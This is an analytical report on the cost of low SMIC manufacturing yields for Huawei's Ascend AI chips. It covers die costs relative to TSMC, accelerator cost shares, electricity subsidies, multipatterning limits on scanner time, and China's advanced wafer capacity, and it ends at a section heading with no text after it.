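One can learn little about SMIC from a finished Ascend chip without knowing which factory made its dies. American restrictions cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, but other companies later placed orders on its behalf. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei obtained about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC in 2024 through Sophgo, which Epoch describes as a shell company. TSMC shipped the chips to China, and an unnamed Taiwanese official told the New York Times that they had ended up with Huawei.

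Estimates of how many of the dies TSMC made rose sharply within a year. In October 2024, Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala wrote of thousands of wafers, which they considered a small volume next to SMIC's own production of the 910B. By March 2025, government officials had told CSIS that TSMC made more than 2 million of the dies. In September, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) put the total at more than 2.9 million and called the stock a "die bank".

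The later numbers are at least consistent with the reported spending. At an illustrative $10,000 per wafer, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers, which hold 4 million 910B dies. A 60 percent yield would give 2.4 million good dies. Reaching 2.9 million would take a yield of about 72 percent or a lower wafer price, and either is plausible for a mature TSMC process.

This stock was large enough to account for nearly all the Ascends that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues report shipments for those years that contain roughly 2 million dies. If a quarter of packages failed, Huawei would have used about 2.6 million dies. SMIC certainly made some of them, but possibly very few. An analyst who divides all the finished chips by SMIC's wafers will therefore overestimate its yield, perhaps by a wide margin.

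A count of finished chips can also understate the number of working dies, because it leaves out those that haven't been packaged. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues expected some working SMIC dies to remain unpackaged in 2025 because Huawei lacked the memory to go with them.

The stock of TSMC dies may also have affected the reported yields. Epoch AI says a teardown of a 910C found dies made by TSMC. If the Financial Times's sources were quoting a yield for the 910C as a product, they could have averaged over dies from both TSMC and SMIC. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stock in 2026, after which finished chips should be better evidence of what SMIC can do.

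### What teardowns of the Kirin 9030 show

The best physical evidence on N+3 comes from the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone chip of about 140 mm², because anyone can buy the phone and cut open its processor. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) compared thin slices of it with a chip made on TSMC's 6 nm process, N6, and calculated a density of 113.4 million transistors per mm² for N+3 and 107.7 million for N6. SMIC has therefore matched the density of a process on which TSMC uses some EUV.

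The slices also show that the finest wires on N+3 repeat every 32.5 nm, about a fifth closer than on N+2 or N6. Double patterning can't reach that spacing with DUV light, so SMIC has to use quadruple patterning, which takes more work than the double patterning N6 needs for its equivalent layers. The next two wiring layers on N+3, at 38 and 40 nm, are close to the limit of double patterning.

SMIC also makes the transistors' fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry the current, taller and narrower. They are about 9.5 times as tall as they are wide, compared with 7.8 times on N6. Ahmad and Wagner explain that such fins control the current better but become fragile and uneven if they are too tall and narrow. They infer from the extra patterning that SMIC's process needs more masks and tighter alignment between layers than N6, and costs more. Some of the chip's cores failed to hold their rated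 top speed, which might reflect heat, power or stability limits.

These are all reasons to expect a lower yield, but none of them measures it. Phones on sale contain only dies that passed their tests, and those dies may look identical under a microscope whether the factory discarded one die in ten or nine in ten. For the same reason, the clean images and similar phones that Patel and colleagues cited in 2023 are weak evidence of a good yield. The measurements in the 2026 teardown also come from a handful of cuts, whereas the defects that ruin chips are scattered over whole wafers.

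A good phone chip also does not show that the Ascend 950 yields well, although Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that SMIC makes the first version, the 950PR, on N+3. The 950PR's dies have nearly three times the area of the Kirin 9030. If the phone chip yielded 80 percent, random defects alone would reduce the larger die's yield to 53 percent. If the phone chip yielded 50 percent, the larger die would yield 14 percent. Huawei could sell an expensive phone at either yield. TrendForce still ranked N+2 ahead of N+3 for yield and stability when it reviewed Cambricon's results for the first three quarters of 2025.

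### Wafer prices and production time

The usual figure for the premium on SMIC's wafer prices is still the 40 to 50 percent that the Financial Times reported in 2024. But prices include profit, and a seller can charge more when customers have no alternative. SMIC's net profit across all its products more than tripled in the second quarter of 2026 amid strong AI demand, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026). Subsidies, on the other hand, may keep the price below the full cost.

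In 2023, Patel and colleagues made a lower estimate based on the costs of the process itself. They calculated that making a 5 nm-class chip without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55 to 60 percent. Lithography was about 30 percent of the cost of the process, so the cost of the whole wafer would rise by less than 20 percent, which they rounded up to 20. They left out lost dies, which they expected to push the real figure higher.

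The summaries of the Financial Times report also refer to "products", not wafers. Contract chipmakers normally charge by the wafer, and most commentators have assumed that the premium applies to wafers. If it applied to working chips instead, it would already account for the lost dies, and SMIC or the state would be absorbing most of their cost.

SMIC's wafers also take longer to finish. JP Morgan estimated that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from wafer start to packaged chip, which Tom's Hardware compares with about three months at TSMC. This may exaggerate the gap, because a more detailed account on 3DTested describes the TSMC figure as wafer time and divides SMIC's eight months into six for the wafer and two for packaging and assembly. On that basis, the fair comparison is six months with three.

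At the financing cost assumed earlier, three extra months add only about $125 to the cost of a $10,000 wafer. The long production time also means that a reported yield based on finished chips describes the process as it was months earlier. An Ascend chip that Huawei finished in February 2025, for example, would have started as a wafer around June 2024.

### The cost of a good die relative to TSMC

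The relative cost of a good die is the ratio of the two wafer costs multiplied by the ratio of the two yields:

SMIC's cost ÷ TSMC's cost = (SMIC's wafer cost ÷ TSMC's wafer cost) × (TSMC's yield ÷ SMIC's yield)

TSMC's yield on a 665 mm² die is also an estimate. It would be 63 percent if TSMC had half of SMIC's reported 0.14 defects per cm². According to CSIS, 41.5 percent of dies were defect-free when Nvidia moved its data-centre chips to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020. Nvidia's die that year measured 826 mm², so the same defect density implies a yield of 49 percent at 665 mm², though the process was newer then. Huawei's target of 60 percent, supposedly the industry standard, is close to the 63 percent estimate.

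| 665 mm² die | SMIC wafer cost relative to TSMC | SMIC yield | TSMC yield | Cost per good die relative to TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to SMIC | 1.2 | 40% | 60% | 1.8 |
| Middle | 1.35 | 30% | 60% | 2.7 |
| Unfavourable to SMIC | 1.5 | 20% | 60% | 4.5 |

The unfavourable case matches the Financial Times' original claims that SMIC's yield is a third of TSMC's and its wafer price up to 50 percent higher. This case is probably too pessimistic if both companies can sell imperfect dies. With one spare core per die, as in the earlier example, 39 percent of SMIC's dies are usable at a defect density of 0.24, and about 80 percent of TSMC's are usable at 0.07. TSMC's yield advantage then shrinks from threefold to twofold, and a usable SMIC die costs about three times as much as a TSMC one, even at the higher wafer price.

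A die the size of the 910B's therefore plausibly costs about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the same die from TSMC, with a central estimate near 3. The 400 mm² dies in the Ascend 950 would cost about 1.6 to 3 times as much as the same dies from TSMC if N+3 had no more defects than N+2. If TrendForce is right that N+3 has a lower yield, the multiple would be higher.

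## How much the extra cost adds to the price of AI compute

A large logic die from SMIC may cost around three times as much as the same die from TSMC, but a buyer of AI compute also pays for memory, packaging, servers, a data centre and electricity. Low logic yield has little direct effect on those prices, so the amount it adds to the final bill depends on the share spent on logic dies.

### What goes into an AI accelerator

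An accelerator is an AI chip package plus the circuit board and power parts it needs to run. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates the production cost of the B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell models. The last item below is the total minus the other items.

| Part of a B200 | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 45% |
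| Packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | $1,000 | 16% |
| Two logic dies of about 800 mm² | $900 | 14% |
| Circuit board, power parts, final assembly and testing | $500 | 8% |

The logic dies do all the arithmetic but account for only a seventh of the cost. Epoch AI assumes a $17,000 wafer and a yield of 40 to 70 percent, most likely 60. The formula from the earlier sections also gives a yield of about 60 percent, or 38 of the 64 dies on a wafer, so each working die costs roughly $440. The loss from failed packages is much less certain, ranging from $420 to $1,700.

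The B200 is typical in this respect. Epoch AI estimates that logic made up 13 percent of component spending across the AI chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in the last quarter of 2025, or 9 to 19 percent under its most extreme assumptions. Memory made up 63 percent, up from 52 percent at the start of 2024.

Huawei doesn't publish its costs, but memory may make up an even larger share of the cost of its best chips. Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reports that grey-market high-bandwidth memory (HBM) typically costs Chinese firms several times what buyers elsewhere pay. The Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 with HBM, can carry 144 gigabytes of it. That much would cost $2,160 at the $15 per gigabyte that Epoch AI uses for the B200, and $6,480 at three times that price. The chip's two logic dies would cost about $400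 at the defect density assumed earlier.

### From wasted dies to a finished accelerator

In the earlier example, the two 665 mm² dies in an Ascend 910C cost $1,412, with $10,000 wafers and a yield of 18 percent (0.26 defects per cm²). At 0.1 defects per cm², the yield would rise to 51 percent and the dies would cost $486. The $926 difference equals 4.6 percent of the $20,000 price that Epoch AI assumes for the 950DT.

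The real 950DT has two 400 mm² dies, so the waste is much smaller. Two good dies cost $396 at the higher defect density and $209 at the lower one, a difference of $187, or less than 1 percent of the price. The 910C has the large dies, but it also sells for less. According to Reuters, its price rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 110,000 yuan, or about $16,400, by September. The extra $926 is almost 6 percent of the September price. If one package in five fails after assembly, more good dies are wasted and the share rises to about 7 percent.

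A more expensive wafer or a much worse yield changes the picture, as these figures for two 665 mm² dies show.

| Wafer price | Yield | Cost of two good dies | Extra cost compared with 51% yield | Extra cost as a share of $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 18% | $1,412 | $926 | 5% |
| $10,000 | 5% | $5,000 | $4,514 | 23% |
| $20,000 | 18% | $2,824 | $1,852 | 9% |
| $20,000 | 5% | $10,000 | $9,028 | 45% |

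The dies cost half of the accelerator's selling price only in the last case. With $10,000 wafers, yield would have to fall to 2.5 percent for the dies to cost that much. Each wafer would then produce two good dies, enough for one package.

A 5 percent yield is well below the published estimates for Ascend dies, which start at 20 percent, but it isn't absurd. It would take a defect density of 0.45 per cm². At that density 54 percent of phone chips would still work, and CSIS heard figures about that low for Huawei's phone processors. But Huawei has switched to smaller dies. At the same density, 17 percent of 400 mm² dies would work, so the two dies in a 950DT would cost only about $850. With dies this size, yield wouldn't dominate the price even on a very poor process.

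The price of the 950DT is uncertain. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) values an order of 160,000 units by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek at $2.56 billion, or $16,000 each. Four days later, Reuters reported that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan, or $37,255, after raising the price by 20 to 50 percent in two months because of memory costs. The increase was at least $6,200, more than six times the cost of the wasted dies in the 665 mm² example.

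The waste becomes a smaller share of the total cost at each later stage. If, for illustration, the server, network, building and cooling together cost as much as a $20,000 accelerator, the total is $40,000. The $926 of waste is then 2.3 percent of the cost of installed compute, excluding electricity.

### How much waste a profit margin can absorb

Gross margin is the share of a product's price that remains after production costs. Nvidia reportedly sells the B200 for $30,000 to $40,000, which gives a gross margin of about 80 percent on the chip. Its company-wide margin is about 73 percent, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's servers and racks to have lower margins than the chips inside them.

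Suppose Nvidia had to make the B200's dies at 0.26 defects per cm². Only 12 percent of the dies would work, and the two good dies in each B200 would cost about $4,300 instead of $900. Packaging failures would also cost more, because each would destroy more expensive dies. The total production cost would rise from $6,400 to about $10,700. At a price of $35,000, the gross margin would fall from 82 percent to 69 percent, still higher than most manufacturers' margins.

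A Chinese company that accepts a lower margin than Nvidia can therefore afford a lot of waste. If it sold accelerators for $20,000 each at a 40 percent margin, it could spend $12,000 making each one.

But some of the margin has to pay for chip design and software, and Huawei spreads those costs over fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million AI chips. If each company spent a hypothetical $3 billion a year on development, that would come to $2,000 per chip for Huawei and about $500 for Nvidia, a difference larger than the cost of the wasted dies.

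The Financial Times reported that the Ascend line became profitable when its yield doubled from 20 to 40 percent. With $10,000 wafers, that improvement would save only $625 on a package with two 665 mm² dies, about 5 percent of the 910C's price at the start of 2026. That saving could make a product profitable if it was already close to breaking even, so the report may not contradict the analysis above.

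But doubling the yield also doubles the number of chips Huawei can sell from the same wafers. Ignoring packaging failures, a wafer would provide dies for 16 packages instead of 8. At the early 2026 price of about $13,400, the extra eight would bring in about $107,000. Huawei would have to pay for more memory and assembly, but not for another wafer. If the report is right, the extra sales probably added more to profits than the cheaper dies did.

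### What weaker chips cost

The older process hurts a chip's performance more than it raises the cost of a die. Epoch AI compares the 950DT with Nvidia's B300, a newer Blackwell model that it prices at roughly $40,000. The B300 can perform 13.5 quadrillion operations a second in FP4, a low-precision number format for AI work, compared with 2 quadrillion for the 950DT. At Epoch's prices, the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar.

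Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read and write its memory, is a fairer measure for some work, such as generating text, where the chip spends much of its time fetching data. The B300 moves 8 terabytes a second and the Ascend 950DT moves 4, so they provide the same bandwidth per dollar if the Ascend costs half as much.

Both comparisons depend on the uncertain price of the 950DT. The figures below keep the B300 at $40,000.

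| Price of a 950DT | B300 arithmetic per dollar relative to 950DT | B300 memory bandwidth per dollar relative to 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| $16,000, from the DeepSeek order | 2.7 times | 0.8 times |
| $20,000, Epoch AI's assumption | 3.4 times | equal |
| $37,255, from Reuters | 6.3 times | 1.9 times |

Better yield would barely change these ratios. If SMIC cut its defect density from 0.26 to 0.1 and Huawei passed the full $187 saving on to buyers, the arithmetic gap at Epoch's price would shrink from 3.38 to 3.34.

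Low yield may have had a larger indirect effect by leading Huawei to make the dies smaller. Keeping the 910C's silicon area would have added about $1,000 to the cost of the two dies, or about 5 percent of the accelerator's price, and given the package 66 percent more silicon. If arithmetic throughput grows in proportion to area, it would also have risen by 66 percent, so the smaller dies look like a poor choice on cost alone.

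The smaller design looks much better if wafers are scarce. At 0.26 defects per cm², a wafer gives enough good dies for 25 packages of the smaller design but only 7 of the larger one. After accounting for the difference in performance, the smaller design still gets about twice as much arithmetic from each wafer. Huawei's choice of the smaller design doesn't prove that wafers were short, because it may also have worried about heat or about having too little memory bandwidth to keep a larger chip busy.

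Weaker chips also need more equipment around them. It takes almost seven 950DTs to match the FP4 arithmetic of one B300, and each needs space in a server and connections to the others. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, using optical cables between racks, while Nvidia's NVL72 links 72 chips within one rack using copper. Epoch AI points out that larger systems need more switches, ports and optical parts, which use power and fail more often.

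Huawei's software adds a further cost that is harder to estimate. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but returned to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers failed to complete a training run. If immature software limited an Ascend to three quarters of an Nvidia chip's utilisation, the 3.4-fold gap in compute per dollar would widen to 4.5-fold.

But Chinese companies can't legally buy a B300, so the comparison is better as a measure of China's disadvantage than as a forecast of what Chinese buyers will do. They can wait for permission to import the weaker H200. McGuire notes that the controls also allow them to rent American chips through foreign cloud services. Many that want chips for a data centre in China will have to buy an expensive Ascend or go without.

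### The electricity penalty

Chips made on older processes generally use more energy for the same calculation. Industry experts cited in TechChannel News' *China cuts data centre energy costs to rev up homegrown chip adoption* say Chinese processors use 30 to 50 percent more power than Nvidia's H20, a reduced-performance chip for the Chinese market. The gap is wider with Nvidia's better chips. Aigazine, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that a CloudMatrix 384 uses more than four times as much power as an NVL72 with Blackwell chips, and 2.5 times as much per unit of compute.

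Local governments have covered much of this cost. In late 2025, the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were offering to cut large data centres' electricity bills by up to half if they used domestic chips. China Economic Review's *China offers tech giants cheap power* says the offers came after several technology companies complained to regulators about the cost of using Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware gives a discounted price of about 0.4 yuan (6 cents) per kilowatt-hour and mentions additional cash incentives.

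With electricity at half price, a chip that uses 30 to 50 percent more power than an H20 costs 25 to 35 percent less to run. A CloudMatrix uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's Blackwell system for the same compute, but its electricity bill is only 25 percent higher.

For an accelerator that draws an assumed 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the discounted electricity bill is about $780 a year. Someone still has to pay the other half of the full bill, or $3,900 over five years. That is four times the cost of the wasted dies in a package with two 665 mm² dies and 20 times the cost of those in a 950DT.

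China has plenty of electricity to run inefficient chips. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States. If all 1.5 million Ascends from 2026 ran continuously at 1.5 kilowatts each, they would use about 0.2 percent of that output. Fortune (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that China will have about 400 gigawatts of spare capacity by 2030. It also reports prices as low as five cents per kilowatt-hour in western provinces, compared with 25 cents in Beijing or Shanghai. Companies that can put their data centres in the west may not need much of a subsidy.

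### Whether China can afford it

The national cost of low yield is the extra cost per chip multiplied by the number of chips. For a 950-type package, the $187 of extra die cost rises to about $234 per working package when one package in five fails. The estimates below apply that figure to three levels of output.

The highest is Nvidia's expected output for 2026, which Epoch AI puts at 23 million H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the rated computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. A 950 provides about half of one, so matching Nvidia would take about 46 million 950s a year. Huawei's production cost is unknown, so the B200's $6,400 serves as a rough stand-in.

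| Annual output | Number of 950-type chips | Extra cost of low yield | Total production cost at $6,400 each | Total price at $20,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's in 2026 | 1.5 million | $0.35 billion | $10 billion | $30 billion |
| Ten times as many | 15 million | $3.5 billion | $96 billion | $300 billion |
| Nvidia's in 2026 | 46 million | $11 billion | $290 billion | $910 billion |

If every package had two 665 mm² dies, the cost of low yield would be about five times as high for the same number of chips. Actual spending on Ascends in 2026 will be well below $30 billion. In *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to hit ~$12B in 2026*, Wu reported for the Financial Times that Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue. Half of the 1.5 million chips Epoch estimates are 950PRs, a cheaper version without high-bandwidth memory. In March, The Standard reported a planned price of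 about 50,000 yuan for the 950PR.

China's third national chip fund has a target of 300 billion yuan, or about $45 billion, which suggests how much the state is willing to spend. At Huawei's 2026 output, a year of wasted dies would cost less than 1 percent of the fund, or about 4 percent if all the dies were large. The state can afford either amount. At ten times the output, the waste would cost 8 percent of the fund each year, which is still manageable for a priority industry.

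The full chip bill, for 15 million accelerators at $20,000 each, would be $300 billion a year. That is nearly seven times the entire fund and six times the $50 billion at which Reuters puts China's AI chip market, but only about 1.5 percent of an economy of roughly $20 trillion. Much of the price would be profit for Huawei and its suppliers, which stays in China, so the production cost of $96 billion is closer to what the country as a whole would give up. A determined government could find that money, though it would also need to pay for the data centres.

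If China matched Nvidia's scale, the waste from low yield alone would use up the chip fund in about four years. The accelerators would cost $910 billion a year to buy at Epoch's assumed price, or more than 4 percent of China's economy, and $290 billion a year to produce. Servers and buildings might double the $910 billion. No Chinese budget is close to this, but yield would account for only about 1 percent of the purchase price. Most of the expense would come from needing 46 million weak chips to do the work of 5.9 million strong ones. All these figures hold only if Chinese factories could make the chips once someone paid for them.

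Chinese cloud companies, which would have to buy most of the accelerators, invest far less in AI data centres than their American rivals. At the end of 2025, McGuire put the American companies' investment at seven times that of the Chinese companies, and cited a Goldman Sachs projection that the ratio would reach nine by 2027. McGuire's main explanation is that the Chinese companies can't get enough chips. If so, their current budgets are a poor guide to what they could pay.

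The size of those budgets could also explain much of the shortfall, even with no limit on supply. A company that spends a seventh as much and gets 3.4 times less arithmetic per dollar gets about a twenty-fourth of the compute. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. The match is partly a coincidence, because cloud companies also spend on things other than chips and Chinese ones also use foreign hardware. Still, low Chinese output is by itself poor evidence of a limit on supply.

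### What else the money could buy

Chinese companies have been reluctant to pay for domestic chips. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025) describes complaints about electricity bills and a ban on foreign AI chips in new data centres that receive state money. The government wouldn't need this ban if companies already found domestic chips good value. The willingness to pay comes largely from the state, which values independence from American suppliers more than its companies do.

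Opportunity cost matters little at the 2026 level of output, because the $0.35 billion lost to low yield would not pay for much else in an industry where one factory costs $10 billion or more. It matters much more for producing ten times as many chips, which might take $96 billion. That money could instead go to memory plants, lithography research or AI developers' salaries, and some of those might add more to China's AI capabilities than another few million Ascends.

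The most important alternative use may be that of the wafers themselves, which could make phone chips instead. In the earlier example, a wafer gives either 321 good phone chips or 50 good dies for the Ascend 950, enough for 25 packages. If each phone chip let Huawei sell a phone at a hypothetical $100 profit, moving one wafer to AI chips would cost the company $32,100 in lost profit, or almost $1,300 per Ascend. That is about seven times the $187 that low yield adds to the cost of each Ascend's dies. Huawei would not lose this profit if SMIC had enough wafers for both products.

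## How low yield limits the number of chips when machines are scarce

A wafer that SMIC uses for phone chips can't also make AI chips. China's output of AI chips therefore depends on how many wafers its factories start, how they divide them between products, and how many dies survive:

finished chips = wafer starts × share given to AI × dies per wafer × yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per package

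Price does not appear in this equation. A buyer who pays more gets more chips only if that changes one of the terms, for example because SMIC moves wafers from phones to AI chips. If the number of wafers for AI chips can't rise, halving the yield halves the output at any price.

CSIS put SMIC's 7 nm production at 20,000 wafers a month in early 2025. The figures below assume that SMIC used all of them for the Ascend 910C, with 80 dies per wafer, two dies per package and a packaging yield of 75 percent.

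| Yield | Good dies per month | Finished 910Cs per month | Finished 910Cs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 320,000 | 120,000 | 1.4 million |
| 40% | 640,000 | 240,000 | 2.9 million |
| 60% | 960,000 | 360,000 | 4.3 million |

The factory processes the same number of wafers in every row. At $10,000 per wafer, it spends $200 million a month whether it gets 120,000 chips or 360,000. To match the last row's output at a yield of 20 percent, SMIC would have to start 60,000 wafers a month, which would require about three times as many machines.

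Smaller dies let the same machines produce more chips. A process that yields 20 percent on the 910C's dies would yield about 38 percent on the Ascend 950's. The same 20,000 wafers would then give about 407,000 finished packages a month instead of 120,000, though each package would contain less silicon.

### How multipatterning uses up scanner time

The number of wafers a factory can start depends on its machines. For lithography, the calculation is:

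wafers per month = scanners × exposures per hour × working hours per month ÷ exposures per wafer

Tom's Hardware says ASML's current flagship immersion scanners process 330 wafers an hour. TMTPost (2023) reports that the head of ASML's China business put the figure at over 300. These speeds count one exposure per wafer, and a wafer that needs 34 exposures has to go through a scanner 34 times. If a scanner runs at 300 wafers an hour for 500 hours in a month, or about 70 percent of the time, it makes 150,000 exposures that month.

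ASML counted 34 immersion exposures for a 7 nm process, and at that number the scanner can handle about 4,400 wafers a month. It could handle almost 16,700 if each wafer needed only 9 exposures, which is ASML's count for EUV. The extra exposures therefore cut the factory's lithography capacity by nearly three quarters, even if every die works.

That comparison overstates DUV's disadvantage, because an EUV machine takes longer per exposure. When ASML made its count, its EUV machines exposed only about 75 wafers an hour, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Nine EUV exposures at that speed take 7.2 minutes, slightly longer than 34 DUV exposures at 300 an hour. EUV machines have become much faster since then, but comparing the number of exposures still exaggerates the difference in machine time.

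DUV and EUV factories print many of the coarser layers in the same way. If a DUV process has 80 lithography steps and EUV replaces 34 of them with 9, the EUV process has 55 steps, so the DUV factory makes about 45 percent more exposures. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese plants need one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC. That estimate is a little higher, and is probably a better guide than the ratio of 34 to 9.

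The extra scanner time multiplies the effect of low yield. The institute estimates that a Chinese factory with a 20 percent yield needs 4.5 to 6 times as many scanner hours for each good die as TSMC does with a 60 percent yield.

A similar equation applies to every other type of machine, and the type with the least capacity determines how many wafers the factory can finish. In December 2024, industry sources told CSIS that SMIC had enough immersion scanners to make 85,000 wafers a month at its two most advanced Shanghai factories, one of which mainly makes 14 nm chips. But it was short of American machines for etching, deposition, inspection and measurement. Quadruple patterning on N+3 makes this kind of shortage worse because it needs more deposition and etching.

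In early 2025, SMIC got many of the missing machines by moving unused equipment from other Chinese factories. According to CSIS, the size of the building then became the next limit. What limited the factory's output had changed within a few months, and it was never the supply of scanners.

### Checking three published claims

CSIS calculated what SMIC could make if it reached its target of 50,000 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2025. At 80 dies per wafer and a yield of 20 percent, that gives 800,000 good dies a month, enough for 400,000 910Cs before packaging losses. If 75 percent survive packaging, the total is 300,000 a month, or 3.6 million a year. This assumes that SMIC uses every 7 nm wafer for Ascends, which CSIS considered unlikely. If it used half of them, the total would be 1.8 million a year.

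Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that SMIC would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to make "millions" of Ascend dies per month. For dies of the 910B's size, this would be wrong even if every die worked, because 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million of them. The same wafers hold 2.9 million 400 mm² dies, and 70 percent of those would have to work to give 2 million, the minimum for "millions".

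They may have meant millions per year. In that case, 20,000 wafers a month would be more than enough, producing 3.8 million good dies a year at a 20 percent yield and 7.7 million at 40 percent. This reading also fits their statement that SMIC could make tens of millions of dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for Ascends, because 45,000 wafers a month at a 40 percent yield would produce about 17 million.

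The largest figure comes from McGuire, who said in ChinaTalk's 2025 interview *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei would need about 11 million wafers to match Nvidia's computing power in 2027. McGuire expected Nvidia to make 7 to 8 million chips that year and its best chip to be 26 times as powerful as Huawei's, so Huawei would need roughly 200 million chips to match it. To convert chips into wafers, McGuire assumed a die yield of 30 percent, a packaging yield of 75 percent and a 50 percent share of wafers for AI.

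With 80 dies per wafer and one die per chip, the calculation is 200 million ÷ (80 × 0.30 × 0.75), or 11.1 million wafers. This matches McGuire's result only if the 50 percent share is left out, so the 11 million wafers are for Ascends alone. SMIC would have to start 22 million in total if it kept half for other products. If each chip used two dies of that size, both figures would double.

McGuire also gave a more pessimistic case, with a 10 percent die yield and a 50 percent packaging yield, and said that making enough chips would take an entire TSMC. By the same formula, it would take 50 million wafers, about three times the 17 million a year that McGuire gives for TSMC.

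Low yield explains only part of the 11 million. Even if every die and package worked, 200 million single-die chips would need 2.5 million wafers a year, or about 208,000 a month, which is more than twice the highest forecast for SMIC in 2027. The rest is because each Huawei chip provides so little computing power. McGuire also assumed for simplicity that both companies would make only their best chips, but acknowledged that this was probably not accurate.

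With figures for 2026, the result is a fifth of McGuire's figure for 2027. Matching Nvidia's output in 2026 would take about 46 million Ascend 950s. Each wafer provides 25 packages, as calculated earlier, and 20 of them work if one in five fails. Huawei would therefore need 2.3 million wafers a year, or about 190,000 a month, which is also out of reach for now.

### How many advanced wafers China can start

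Estimates of China's capacity for 7 nm and better chips differ by a factor of two or three, even for the same year.

| Source | Estimate or target | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, March 2025 | SMIC's 7 nm production at the time | 20,000 |
| CSIS, March 2025 | SMIC's target for the end of 2025 | 50,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | SMIC's capacity at the end of 2025 | 45,000 |
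| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | SMIC's capacity in 2026 | 60,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | SMIC's capacity in 2027 | 80,000 |
| Nikkei Asia, 2026 | China's output at the time | Under 20,000 |
| Nikkei Asia, 2026 | China's target for one to two years later | 100,000 |

The newest figures come from Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, which cites two people for the current output and the target of 100,000 wafers. One of them also gave a goal of adding 500,000 wafers by 2030. The article does not say what period the figures cover, but Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* interprets them as monthly and the 2030 goal as a total of 500,000.

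If Nikkei Asia's sources are right, SMIC missed its 2025 target by a wide margin and made no more advanced wafers in early 2026 than a year before. Part of the gap may arise because Patel and colleagues forecast capacity, while Nikkei Asia reported output, and a factory can have machines installed that it can't yet run at full speed.

Huawei's phones provide a rough check on the capacity estimates. McGuire says that China makes more than 50 million 7 nm smartphone chips a year. If they were all the size of the Kirin 9020, with 321 good dies per wafer, they would use about 13,000 wafers a month. If total capacity were 20,000 wafers a month, only 7,000 would be left for AI chips, laptops, servers and telecoms equipment. That is possible, but it would make wafers for AI chips very scarce. If capacity were 60,000, 47,000 would be left, and logic dies would be plentiful. Patel and colleagues use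 the higher figures, so they expected memory to limit Huawei's output instead.

New producers might add to SMIC's total. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, has begun making 7 nm chips, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, and might reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Nikkei Asia reports that Huawei gave Hua Hong technical support.

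Huawei is also building its own network of factories. In 2025, Patel and colleagues cited reports suggesting that these factories could together make more than SMIC by 2026. But Nikkei Asia later described one of them, PengXinWei, as a research base with pilot production lines, and said that another, Dongguan Guangmao, aims to make chips more advanced than 10 nm. Neither appears to have been making AI chips in volume at the time.

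### Who gets the wafers

Many Chinese chip designers now compete for SMIC's 7nm production lines, and they have few alternatives without access to foreign factories. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, July 2026) describes this capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design.

Two people told Nikkei Asia that central and local governments help decide how much capacity each company receives, so wafers may not go to the designer that offers the most, as they would in an ordinary market. Huawei comes first, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and several smaller firms. According to CSIS, Huawei also has enough influence over SMIC to restrict what its competitors get.

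When an AI chip designer wins more wafers, China's total AI compute rises only if those wafers would otherwise have gone to other products, or if the designer gets more compute from each wafer than the company it outbid. If Cambricon outbids Huawei for 1,000 wafers, for example, China gets more Siyuan chips but fewer Ascends.

The most obvious way to free capacity for AI chips is to make fewer phone chips. According to Patel and colleagues, SMIC gave only a small part of its advanced capacity to Ascends in 2025 because the smaller phone processors were better business. They argue that China has no strategic reason to make so many phone chips at home, since TSMC can still make them for Oppo and Xiaomi. Huawei can't use TSMC for its phone chips, so it would have to sell fewer phones if SMIC made fewer of them. They also believe that Huawei gets its server processors and some of its networking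 chips from TSMC through other companies. If so, this leaves more of SMIC's capacity for AI chips, and tighter enforcement would make these products compete with AI chips for that capacity.

### SMIC's accounts as a test of scarcity

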